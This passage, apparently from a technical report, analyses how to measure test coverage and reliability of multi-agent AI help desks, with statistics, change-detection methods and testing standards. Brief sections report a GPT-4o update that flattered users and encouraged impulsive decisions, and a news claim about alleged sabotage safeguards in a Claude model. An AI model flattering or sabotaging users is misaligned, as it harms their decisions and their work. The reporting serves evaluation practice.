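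*AgentAssay* reports a larger reduction, from 100 runs to 22, which cut the average cost of a check from $0.287 to $0.064. But every run succeeded, which is close to the best case for a sequential test, so the experiments don't show how often the method catches a real problem.

The cost of a run varies widely with its length. The 7,605 runs in these experiments cost $227, or about three cents each, while the paper puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15. The travel company's 464 runs could therefore cost from $14 to nearly $7,000. At the upper end, a test that stops early is well worth the trouble.

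### How consistent are agents from run to run?

The best data for a company like this come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 507 customer-service and office tasks, 104 of them in travel and hospitality. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and a program checked whether the database ended up in the right state. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

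| Model | Success rate per run | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Success rate on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 look almost the same after one run of each task, but they fail in different ways. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures are on tasks it rarely solves, so a few runs of each task will expose them. Kimi-K3 solves many tasks about half the time, so one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

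If every task were equally hard for Claude Opus 5, it would have a 0.03% chance of solving a given task 20 times in a row. It did this on nearly half of the tasks, so its failures are heavily concentrated in the others. This is a reason to test many different requests before repeating any of them hundreds of times. GPT-5.4, the best model on the travel tasks, succeeded in 68% of its attempts.

An average can also hide this instability. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The overall score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose software failures, running each case three times. A weaker model gave mixed results on 32% to 36% of cases, compared with 7% or 8%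 for a stronger one.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of stability with a formula. If an agent succeeds in a share $p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, its consistency is

$$C=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(1-p_t).$$

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if the agent succeeds in half of them. Four successes in five runs score only 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

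Researchers ran each task five times and found low consistency in all 15 models, with only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases. Results varied even with the temperature at zero, partly because of rounding differences in the provider's hardware, so repeated runs are still needed at that setting. Even five runs can miss failures, since a task that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five and being counted as perfectly consistent.

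Short tasks may need fewer repetitions. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent tested the screens of a car's entertainment system, running six scenarios five times each. Scenarios with one to three steps gave the same result every time, while those with more than seven were less stable. The agent never reached conflicting verdicts on the same scenario, but some runs ended without a verdict. A tester who discards such runs as technical errors would overestimate the agent's reliability.

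The steps an agent takes can also vary between runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) analysed 1,140 runs of six older models on 19 tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, but the inputs to those tools were less similar, at 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word. Where the order of tools was stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it wasn't. The travel company could therefore treat an unstable order of tool calls as a warning sign before anyone has judged the replies.

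Yagubyan calls the varying inputs harmless because they did not predict failure. That may be true of search terms and the wording of an email, but it would not be true of the amount of a refund.

Some of the variation comes from the oracle. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found that the standard deviation of GPT-5.4's success rate was 1.21 points across full repetitions of a test and 0.95 points when the judging model only rescored the same recorded runs. If a language model judges the company's conversations, judging a few of them several times will show how much of the apparent inconsistency comes from the judge.

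An agent's reported confidence cannot replace these measurements. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), agents succeeded in 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%.

### Does higher coverage go with finding more faults?

Repeating each test makes it more informative, but doesn't show whether the coverage figure predicts the chance of failure. Researchers have debated the same question about ordinary programs for decades.

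Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' own tests for five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines. The sets had fixed sizes, such as 3, 10, 30 or 100 tests. They measured each set's coverage and the share of inserted faults it detected.

Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage and fault detection rose together, but mainly because both rise with the number of tests. Among test sets of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more closely correlated with fault detection. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected parts of a program but should not be a target.

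Another study at the same conference seemed to contradict this. Gopinath and colleagues compared 250 Java projects and found a strong correlation between statement coverage and fault detection, which accounting for test-set size did not improve. Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes joined others in writing a reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that comparisons should not hold the number of tests fixed, because developers raise coverage partly by adding tests, and large test sets with low coverage hardly exist in practice. They recommend comparing methods of choosing tests by how many faults each finds for the same effort.

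That is also the better question for the travel company, which has to decide how to use its next 464 runs. But the argument doesn't make coverage a good measure of quality. If coverage rises mostly because the company runs more tests, a reader can learn nearly as much from the number of tests.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) compared the coverage of tests written by language models with the number of real bugs they caught. The correlations were below 0.5 across all the test sets, but moderate to strong when each model's results were averaged. Together with the two studies from 2014, this suggests that coverage can separate generally thorough testers from careless ones, but is much worse at ranking test sets for the same program.

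The relation between coverage and fault detection may also be far from linear. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites a study by Chekam and colleagues in which fault detection rose significantly only once coverage was already high. If this applies to agents, going from 40% to 60% coverage might reveal few additional faults. Tambon and colleagues found almost the reverse for coverage of prompt requirements. In sets of three tests, raising coverage from zero to 100% increased the chance of detecting a fault by seven to nine percentage points, but the gain vanished in larger sets, which already detected most faults.

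These are all correlations. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) notes that earlier work on coverage and new bugs had not established causation. A careful team may both write more tests and make fewer mistakes.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about neural networks. In 2017, Pei and colleagues introduced DeepXplore, a testing tool that measures neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test activates. The measure is analogous to the share of lines of code that tests run. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to raise neuron coverage and found that these tests detected fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some of the network's answers over others. Other researchers have since proposed refinements, including a 2023 measure by Yuan, Pang and Wang based on the combined output of each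 layer of neurons, but none has become a standard measure of how well a network has been tested. The travel company couldn't use any of these measures with closed commercial models, because it can't see the neurons.

### From coverage to a probability of failure

Even with a perfect correlation, the company would not know how often its customers will meet a failure. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for self-driving cars. Coverage shows which situations the tests included, but the remaining risk also depends on how often each situation occurs (the operational profile), which coverage does not measure.

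They define the probability of failure per scenario as the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use. If the scenarios fall into $n$ types, it is

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i\,Op_i,$$

where $Op_i$ is the share of real use that belongs to type $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the failure rate within that type. In their model, a fully specified scenario either causes a failure or doesn't. For agents, $\theta_i$ also has to include the randomness between runs of the same scenario.

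Suppose the travel company's tests include every listed scenario, and the agents fail in 5% of the sessions of just one type. The effect depends on which type it is:

| | Baggage and flight information | A former partner asks for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Share of sessions | 40% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate in those sessions | 5% | 5% |
| Failure rate over all sessions | 2% | 0.005% |
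| Failures in 100,000 sessions | 2,000 | 5 |

The overall rates differ by a factor of 400, with the same coverage and the same failure rate in the affected sessions.

Successful runs tell the company a little even without a profile. If it runs 16 types of request 29 times each without a failure, it can say that no type fails more than 9.8% of the time, provided that the runs resemble real sessions of that type. The overall failure rate is then no more than 9.8%, whatever mix of these types customers send. To claim a lower rate, the company needs to know each type's share of requests, which it can estimate from its logs. It also needs to know how often deployers choose each configuration, because a failure in an unpopular one affects few customers.

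These shares of sessions can also change quickly, because customers tell each other which stories work. If former partners' requests grew from 0.1% to 5% of sessions, the overall failure rate would rise fiftyfold, from 0.005% to 0.25%, with no change to the product or its test coverage.

A failure rate from simulated customers needs a further check, and Zhao and colleagues propose comparing it with the rate from a limited sample of real use. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require at least a 95% chance that the two estimates lie within two percentage points of each other. They calculate only an 83% chance, so the simulator fails the check. They warn that the method works poorly for rare failures, since a small real sample will usually contain none.

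### When random sampling finds more than chosen scenarios

Zhao and colleagues show that testing every type of scenario equally can be better or worse than replaying random sessions from the logs. They use a simple model in which a system has a single fault, and the developers fix it completely if a test reveals it.

If a fault causes failures in a share $q$ of real use, $t$ random tests miss it with probability $(1-q)^t$. A tester could instead divide the same $t$ tests equally among $n$ types of scenario. If only one type contains the fault and it makes up a share $s$ of real use, the failure rate within it is $q/s$, and the tests miss the fault with probability $(1-q/s)^{t/n}$. For small failure rates, random sampling is better when $s$ is greater than $1/n$, because it then runs more tests of the faulty type on average, and equal division is better when $s$ is smaller.

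For the travel company's 464 runs and 16 types of request, the dividing line is a share of 1/16, or about 6%:

| Fault | Chance that 464 random sessions find it | Chance that 29 runs of each type find it |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage and flight information, 40% of sessions | 99.99% | 77% |
| Former partner's refund, 0.1% of sessions | 2% | 77% |

If the product has both faults, dividing the runs equally finds more of them on average, but random sampling is still better for customers. The expected failure rate after testing is about 0.005% with random sampling and 0.45% with equal division, because equal division has a 23% chance of missing the common fault.

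Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems, in which Edward Adams found that over 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of these faults without any customer noticing.

This comparison treats all failures as equally bad. A wrong baggage allowance may cost the company a few euros of an employee's time, but giving a traveller's former partner access to their travel plans could put the traveller in danger. With the numbers above, equal division is better if the rare failure is more than about 120 times as bad as the common one.

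The company could combine the methods by replaying 232 random sessions and using the other 232 runs on the four types of request where a mistake would do the most harm, at 58 runs each. This plan has a 99% chance of finding the baggage fault and a 95% chance of finding the refund fault, as long as the four types include the former partner's request.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Both methods can miss behaviour that has never occurred in a test. Statisticians have a way to estimate how often such behaviour will turn up, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If $n$ observations include $f_1$ kinds of behaviour that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is approximately

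$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If many kinds have been seen only once, that suggests others have not been seen yet.

If the 20 paths in the earlier example, eight of which occurred once, came from 100 runs, the chance that the next run follows a new path is about 8/100, or 8%. *AgentAssay*'s formula estimated 28 paths in total, so path coverage was 71%, but the paths found probably account for about 92% of sessions because the missing ones are rare. The 92% figure is more useful to a company that wants to know what its customers will experience. Even if every unseen path fails, those paths can add at most about eight percentage points to the failure rate.

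Marcel Böhme brought these methods to software testing in 2018. He treated each behaviour of a program as a species and each test input as a sample. When a long series of random tests has found no fault, the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is an upper estimate of the chance that it will reveal a fault, provided that a fault would show up as a new behaviour.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a species. If the travel company counts every differently worded reply as a new behaviour, then, judging by Yagubyan's data, almost all of them will occur only once, and the estimate will stay close to 100% however long the company tests. If it counts only the order of tool calls, the estimate will be much lower, but a refund of the wrong amount will count as the same behaviour as a correct one. A reasonable compromise is to record which agent acted, which tool it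 called and whether the amount was within the limit.

The estimate also assumes that runs are independent samples from the same source, which isn't true for tools that learn from earlier tests. In 2021, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that the usual estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for coverage-guided fuzzing, the technique that FLARE uses. The company should therefore calculate $f_1/n$ from randomly chosen customer sessions.

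## What becomes of a coverage figure when a model, tool or prompt changes?

A coverage figure describes the product as it was when the tests ran. Suppose the travel company has covered every pair of values, and then something changes. (The approval rule removes only one pair, so the arithmetic here ignores it and uses all 250.)

If the company offers a fifth model, E, for both model settings, this adds nine pairs of coordinator and specialist models, and 2 × 16 = 32 pairs of E with the values of the other six settings. The total rises to 291 pairs. The existing tests still cover the original 250, but none of them uses E, so coverage falls to 250/291, or 85.9%.

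If a provider instead replaces model A with a different model and keeps the name, the inventory stays at 250 pairs. But 39 of those pairs contain A, seven of them model pairs, and their tests were run on a model that customers will no longer use. Counting only the tests that still apply, coverage is 211/250, or 84.4%. The company's report will still show 100% because it matches tests to names.

A change can also add a setting, such as a choice of three levels of reasoning effort. This setting adds 3 × 24 = 72 pairs. If all the old tests ran at the medium level, they already cover 24 of these.

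| Change | Pairs listed | Pairs with current evidence | Coverage | Fewest configurations that restore 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth model added | 291 | 250 | 85.9% | 9 |
| Model A replaced behind its name | 250 | 211 | 84.4% | 7 |
| Reasoning effort becomes a setting | 322 | 274 | 85.1% | 8 |

The last column uses the lower limit from Krupke and colleagues. For example, the nine new model pairs need nine configurations, which have enough room for the other 32 new pairs. Three-way coverage would fall further, to 80.6% with the fifth model and 78.0% after the replacement.

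The 84.4% figure may be too high. In the company's array of 16 configurations, another 29 pairs don't contain A but were tested only in configurations that did. For example, coordinator B was tested with prompt 2 only in configuration 5, where the specialist was A. That old run still counts only if a faulty pair fails whatever the other settings are. If failure also depends on the specialist, leaving out all 29 pairs lowers coverage to about 73%. Rerunning the seven configurations with A (1 to 5, 9 and 13) restores both figures.

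A change to a shared part invalidates more of the coverage. All three tool sets contain the look-up tool, so changing it removes the evidence for 63 pairs, and the company has to rerun all 16 configurations. Rewriting prompt 2 affects only 21 pairs, and rerunning four configurations (3, 5, 10 and 16) covers them again. Because the company controls its prompts, it can give the new text a new version number, which makes the gap in coverage visible.

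### How providers found their own changes

OpenAI and Anthropic have described several changes of this kind in detail, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

| Product | What changed | Dates | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | further training, same name | 24–29 April 2025 | usage data and user feedback |
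| Claude Sonnet 4 | some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | user reports |
| Claude Code | lower default reasoning effort | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | user reports |
| Claude Code | a bug kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | user reports |
| Claude Code | a new prompt line limited the length of replies | 16–20 April 2026 | tests that removed one prompt line at a time |

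An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, but a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. The evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. At the initial rate, 29 runs with one request each would have had a 79% chance of never reaching a wrong server. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same server, so failures clustered in certain conversations, and repeated runs were less independent than the usual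 formulas assume.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its three problems came from the harness and its settings. They affected companies that had built on Anthropic's agent software but not those that called the models directly. Anthropic had announced the lower default reasoning effort inside the product, but most users kept it. The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Tests could have covered every item in an inventory and still missed the bug if the inventory didn't include "customer returns after an hour".

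The prompt line had also passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model every time it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

User complaints don't always mean that the model has changed. When users reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had got worse, its developers tested each type of hardware, recent versions of the program and two months of prompt changes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large cause. Older hardware did slightly worse, and a bug that made replies switch languages affected under 0.25% of sessions. The operational profile had also changed, because users had connected more tools and more of their sessions had grown long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowers accuracy.

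Some unannounced changes are deliberate. According to *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026), Anthropic says it removed undisclosed research safeguards from the original Fable 5 in June 2026. Earlier tests of research tasks may no longer describe that model.

### Detecting a replaced model from outside

A customer can check for changes without waiting for complaints. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for over four months to 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model). They asked for one token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the team compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the previous 24.

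The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly published weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, which would mean three or four a year across the travel company's four models. The OpenAI data cover only 6.9 endpoint-years, so the true rate there could still be as high as about 0.4 a year per endpoint. At GPT-4.1's prices, this monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint, but it requires probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach return.

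*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the reply itself. It searches for prompts at which the model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice as large.

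Neither method shows whether a change matters to customers, so the best response to an alarm is to rerun the affected configurations. The daily check would probably miss a fault that affects 0.8% of traffic, because it uses only 15 requests.

### Tools that change while a request waits

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The study then used a language model to make similar changes to 123 servers. Scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because these changes were simulated, real updates may lower scores by more or less.

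Adding and modifying tools both hurt performance, while removing unneeded tools made little difference. If the travel company adds a hotel tool to its booking set, it should therefore treat the whole set as changed, even for customers who only want a flight.

A tool can also change after an agent decides to call it but before the call runs. The main example in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) is GitHub's MCP server, which can create repositories. If the agent gives only a name, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository and version 1.3.0 creates a public one. An agent that has read the 1.4.0 description can correctly leave out the privacy option when it creates a private repository. If the call reaches a server that still runs 1.3.0, the repository will be public.

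They also tested what happens when a tool changes while a call waits for permission. In all 12 runs, the harness carried out the old call with its new meaning. This was a laboratory test with an artificial tool, but the travel company's human approval creates the same delay. While a refund call that omits the amount waits for approval, an update might change its meaning from "refund the fee" to "refund the ticket". An employee could then approve the call intending to refund the fee. Tests of refund tools with approval on would miss this error if the tool never changed during a test.

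Checking a tool's description is not enough to tell whether its behavior has changed. Two versions of the database tool DBHub had the same relevant description, but in read-only mode the older one changed data and the newer one blocked the changes.

### What pinning can and cannot guarantee

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a model or tool instead of whatever is current. The company can also pin its prompts and harness. Pinning prevents most planned updates from reaching customers unannounced, and OpenAI's clean record suggests that some providers keep pinned models stable.

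Pinning a model fixes its weights but not the servers that run it. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

Pinning also keeps old faults. A company that stays on the older DBHub keeps a read-only mode that doesn't work. And when a supplier withdraws the pinned version, waiting calls can't run. In one of Kim and Kang's comparisons, only three of six waiting calls would have kept their meaning under the other version. Exact pinning blocked all six. Their own method, which analyses the tool's source code beforehand, completed the three safe calls and blocked the others, but somebody has to write and review an analysis profile for each tool.

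Version numbers help only if the supplier uses them carefully. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends raising the major number for changes that break a tool's input format, and keeping the old format available during a transition. GitHub changed the default between versions 1.3 and 1.4, which both accept the same call, so a tester who watched only major numbers would have missed the change.

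### Retesting only what changed

After model A is replaced, running each of the seven affected configurations 29 times takes 203 runs for one customer request, compared with 464 for the full array. Across all 16 booking-change scenarios, this takes four and a half days instead of ten. *AgentAssay* estimates that checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each costs $25,000 to $75,000 for leading models.

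Extending an array step by step sometimes produces no more configurations than building a new one. The company's 16 configurations plus nine for the fifth model make 25, the minimum for a new array with five models. Extending the original 16 to cover the reasoning-effort setting gives 24, while a new array might need only 16. Running just the eight additions is still less work this time, but a company that reruns the whole list for every release should rebuild it occasionally.

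These retests catch broken configurations but not small declines. A tester needs about 1,400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87%. Pooling runs from several configurations can supply that many, but the tester can then detect only a fall in their average success rate.

### What recorded runs can still show

Recorded runs can halve that cost by supplying the results for the old version, provided that the tools and requests are still the same. They are also useful after some other changes:

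| What changed | What recordings can show | What needs new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory or oracle | coverage and verdicts under the new rules | paths that no recording contains |
| Harness code | how the new code handles old model replies | how the model reacts to the new harness |
| Tool | whether old calls now have different effects, if replayed on a test copy | which calls the model makes after reading the new description |
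| Model or prompt | the old success rate, for comparison | all of the new behaviour |

A recording contains the old model's choices. Suppose the old model looked up the booking, saw a flexible ticket and issued a refund. The new model might first ask the customer a question that the recording doesn't answer. Feeding the new model the recorded conversation up to a given point would show its next step, but every later message depends on that step, and the new model might never have reached that point on its own.

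*AgentAssay* reports that four of its six types of test can use recordings instead of new model calls, cutting costs by up to 100%. This saving applies to measuring coverage or applying a stricter oracle to old conversations, but finding out whether a new model is worse than the old one requires running the new model.

### Approving changes in advance

American rules for medical devices offer a way to plan for updates. When a manufacturer first applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes to the device's AI software. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise those changes in advance, so the manufacturer need not submit a new application when it makes them. The FDA finalised its guidance in December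 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the travel company, the replacement of one specialist model could look like this:

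| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Modification | Replace specialist model A with a newer dated version from the same provider. The tools, permissions and operating domain stay the same. |
| Method | Run the four configurations with specialist A 29 times each on all 16 booking-change scenarios. Check the database after each run. Switch 5% of customers first and keep the old version available. |
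| Impact | The new model might refund the wrong amount or reveal another person's trip. One such case stops the switch. |

Writing down the pass mark before the test is probably the most useful part of such a plan, because it prevents the company from lowering the standard after seeing the results. The plan suits changes the company makes itself, like a new prompt or a move to another pinned model. A new role or a higher refund limit would extend the operating domain and should get a fresh review.

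The plan works less well for changes made by suppliers. A device manufacturer decides when to update its own software, while the travel company may learn of a replaced model from an alarm or a customer complaint. The company can still plan its response, such as requiring human approval for refunds until the seven configurations have passed again. No regulator judges whether the company's plan is strict enough, so a deployer who relies on the company's coverage figure would have to ask to see the plan.

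## Which coverage claims can be defended, and how should they be reported?

A deployer comparing help desks might read that the travel company's product has "100% test coverage", a phrase that could describe very different test records. According to TMAP's *Coverage, coverage type and coverage ratio*, part of a guide to testing methods, a coverage percentage has no meaning until readers know which possibilities it counts.

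### Six claims about the same product

The company can replace the phrase with a specific claim. The claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest by how much a deployer could conclude from each about what customers will experience.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These configurations ran. | The settings, read back from the running system in every test |
| Every allowed pair of values ran. | The same record, the full list of settings and values, and the rules that forbid combinations |
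| The tests observed every declared tool and delegation. | The developer's list of both, and the harness's log of calls and handoffs by the real models |
| The tests tried every listed type of scenario. | The list, the conversations, and a check that each conversation belongs to its type |
| No run failed, so the failure rate for this mix of use is below a stated limit. | Randomly drawn sessions, the number of runs, an oracle with a known error rate, and unchanged versions |
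| The product is safe in every configuration. | More than any finite set of tests can provide |

A stronger claim does not always include the weaker ones. For example, tests of a single configuration can use all of its tools but only one model. The company should therefore state every claim it has evidence for, not just the strongest.

### What each claim leaves open

Suppose the company runs every allowed configuration in which the specialists use model A. These 1,080 configurations are a quarter of the total. They cover 189 of the 249 allowed pairs (76%) and miss the rest because no test involves a specialist on model B, C or D. The covering array covers all 249 pairs with 16 configurations.

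The array can still leave most of the product unused. If the only test request is a question about baggage, the tests cover every pair of settings even though no agent changes a booking. A claim about tools and delegations therefore needs evidence from the harness's log. It also needs runs with the real models, because a scripted reply can trigger any handoff the tester chooses.

The inventory of tools and delegations can shrink by accident, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh count only the agents that a conversation can reach from the starting agent through declared delegations. If a developer mistakenly deletes the delegation from the coordinator to the complaints specialist, the specialist drops out along with its tools and handoffs, and the inventory for the largest configuration shrinks from 22 items to 16. Tests that covered everything except complaints then score 100% instead of 73%, although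 customers with complaints can no longer reach the right agent. Forgetting to declare a restriction has a similar effect, because the method skips any pairing of agent and tool that the developer has listed as neither allowed nor forbidden. A report should give the size of the inventory and explain any decrease since the previous report.

Even when the list of tools and delegations is complete, a test suite can exercise all of them using only conversations in which customers change their own flights and cancel their own tickets. Such a suite doesn't test what happens when someone asks for a former partner's refund.

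Testing every type of scenario once is weak evidence about how often the product fails. A list of scenarios also doesn't show how often each one occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues describe an operating domain as an operational profile without its probability distribution, so the company has to get the frequencies from somewhere else. They also criticise how arbitrarily testers divide continuous quantities. For example, the travel company's band "two days or more before departure" includes flights three days away and 300 days away, and a test of either counts as covering the whole band.

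A random sample of sessions can be used to estimate how often the system fails. If 300 sessions drawn at random from last month's logs all succeed, the failure rate for that mix of customers and configurations is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. But a configuration used in 0.5% of sessions could fail every time, leaving its deployer with a product that never works, while the overall failure rate stayed below 1%. A sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including no sessions from that configuration.

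### Why tests cannot show that every configuration is safe

Let $T$ be the set of situations the company has tested, where a situation includes the configuration, the customer's messages, the contents of the database and the time between messages. $T$ is finite, but customers can always write a longer message or wait another day, so some situation $x$ lies outside $T$ even after the company has tested all 4,320 configurations. Imagine a second product that behaves exactly like the tested one in every situation in $T$, but pays a refund to the wrong person in $x$. Both products produce the same test results, so the company can't tell from those results which of the two it has built.

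The second product is plausible. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and Anthropic's tests all passed. Randomness adds to the problem, because even a hundred successes in $x$ itself would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

To say anything about untested situations, the company needs an assumption that connects them to the tested ones. Pairwise coverage is informative about the other 4,304 configurations if most failures depend on one or two settings. The limit on the failure rate applies next month if next month's customers resemble last month's. Both assumptions are reasonable but could be wrong, so a report should state them.

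In a safety case, a defeater is a doubt that would invalidate the argument. Looking for defeaters is a good way to check a coverage claim before publishing it. A failed run in an allowed configuration directly contradicts a claim of safety. If the model has been replaced by another under the same name, the claim no longer has valid evidence. A failure that occurs only when three settings are combined undermines the inference from "we tested all pairs" to "the other configurations probably work", even if every test result is correct.

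The company can make some claims about every configuration, but these have to come from the design. If the harness never gives the booking specialist the refund tool, the specialist can't issue a refund through that tool in any configuration, whatever a customer writes. Reviewers can check this by reading the harness code, then run tests to catch anything they misread. This claim is much narrower than "safe", but a deployer can rely on it more than on thousands of conversations in which the specialist happened to behave.

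### Why separately tested agents do not make a tested system

A deployer might also hear that each agent passed its own tests. A US government notice on the security of AI agents (Federal Register, 2026) counts the software that coordinates several agents as part of the system. Tests of single agents leave that software out and replace the other agents' messages with ones a tester wrote.

Suppose the coordinator marks customers as "verified" once they log in, and never before, while the refund specialist issues refunds only to verified customers. Each agent's tests confirm that it follows its rule. But the specialist takes "verified" to mean that the customer owns the booking. When the owner's former partner logs in and asks for a refund, both agents do what their tests require and the money goes to the wrong person.

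The success rates don't carry over either. If $m$ stands for a message that the coordinator may send, the specialist's success rate inside the system is

$$P(\text{success})=\sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{success}\mid m).$$

The coordinator determines $P(m)$, how often each message occurs. Say the specialist succeeds 99% of the time when the message includes the booking number and 60% of the time when it doesn't. A tester who always includes the number will measure 99%. If one coordinator omits the number from 10% of its messages and another omits it from 40%, the specialist succeeds 95% of the time with the first and 83% with the second. Both coordinators would pass a test that only checks whether they choose the right specialist. This is why the array treats the two models as a pair.

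### What the testing standards require

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 (ISO, 2021) lists coverage measures for 20 techniques or families of techniques, including combinatorial testing, scenario testing and branch testing. For each technique, the tester starts with a test model, a description of the part of the product under test, such as a list of settings and values. The tester then identifies coverage items in the model and writes test cases for them.

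The standard gives four examples of combinatorial testing. Each would let the travel company report 100% by its own measure:

| Technique | What has to occur | Configurations needed | Allowed pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each choice | every value at least once | 4 | at most 45% |
| Base choice | the default, then every other value with the rest left at their defaults | 17 | 56% |
| Pair-wise | every pair of values | 16 | 100% |
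| All combinations | every configuration | 4,320 | 100% |

A company that reports "100% combinatorial coverage" could therefore have run only four configurations. The standard's term "P-V pair" makes the claim easier to misread, because it means one parameter with one of its values, such as "memory on", and not a pair of values from two settings. The rest of the testing literature calls full coverage of P-V pairs one-way coverage.

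A claim of conformance to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 is no clearer, because an organisation may claim full conformance after meeting the requirements for a single technique. ISO's own example is a company that uses only boundary value analysis, the testing of extreme inputs. This is reasonable for a catalogue from which each project picks the techniques it needs. The organisation must also declare whether it claims full or tailored conformance and justify any departures, but a deployer still has to ask which techniques it chose.

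ISO has begun to apply these standards to AI. In November 2025 it published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, with requirements and guidance for using the 29119 series on AI systems and choosing tests according to the risks (ISO, 2025). The final draft has separate clauses for common and specialist coverage measures (ISO, 2025). ISO lists a further part as in preparation, which will cover the quality of systems that generate text from text prompts, including how to interpret and document results. Judging by its title, that part may not cover systems that also take actions, such as paying refunds.

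### What the newer guidance on AI evaluation adds

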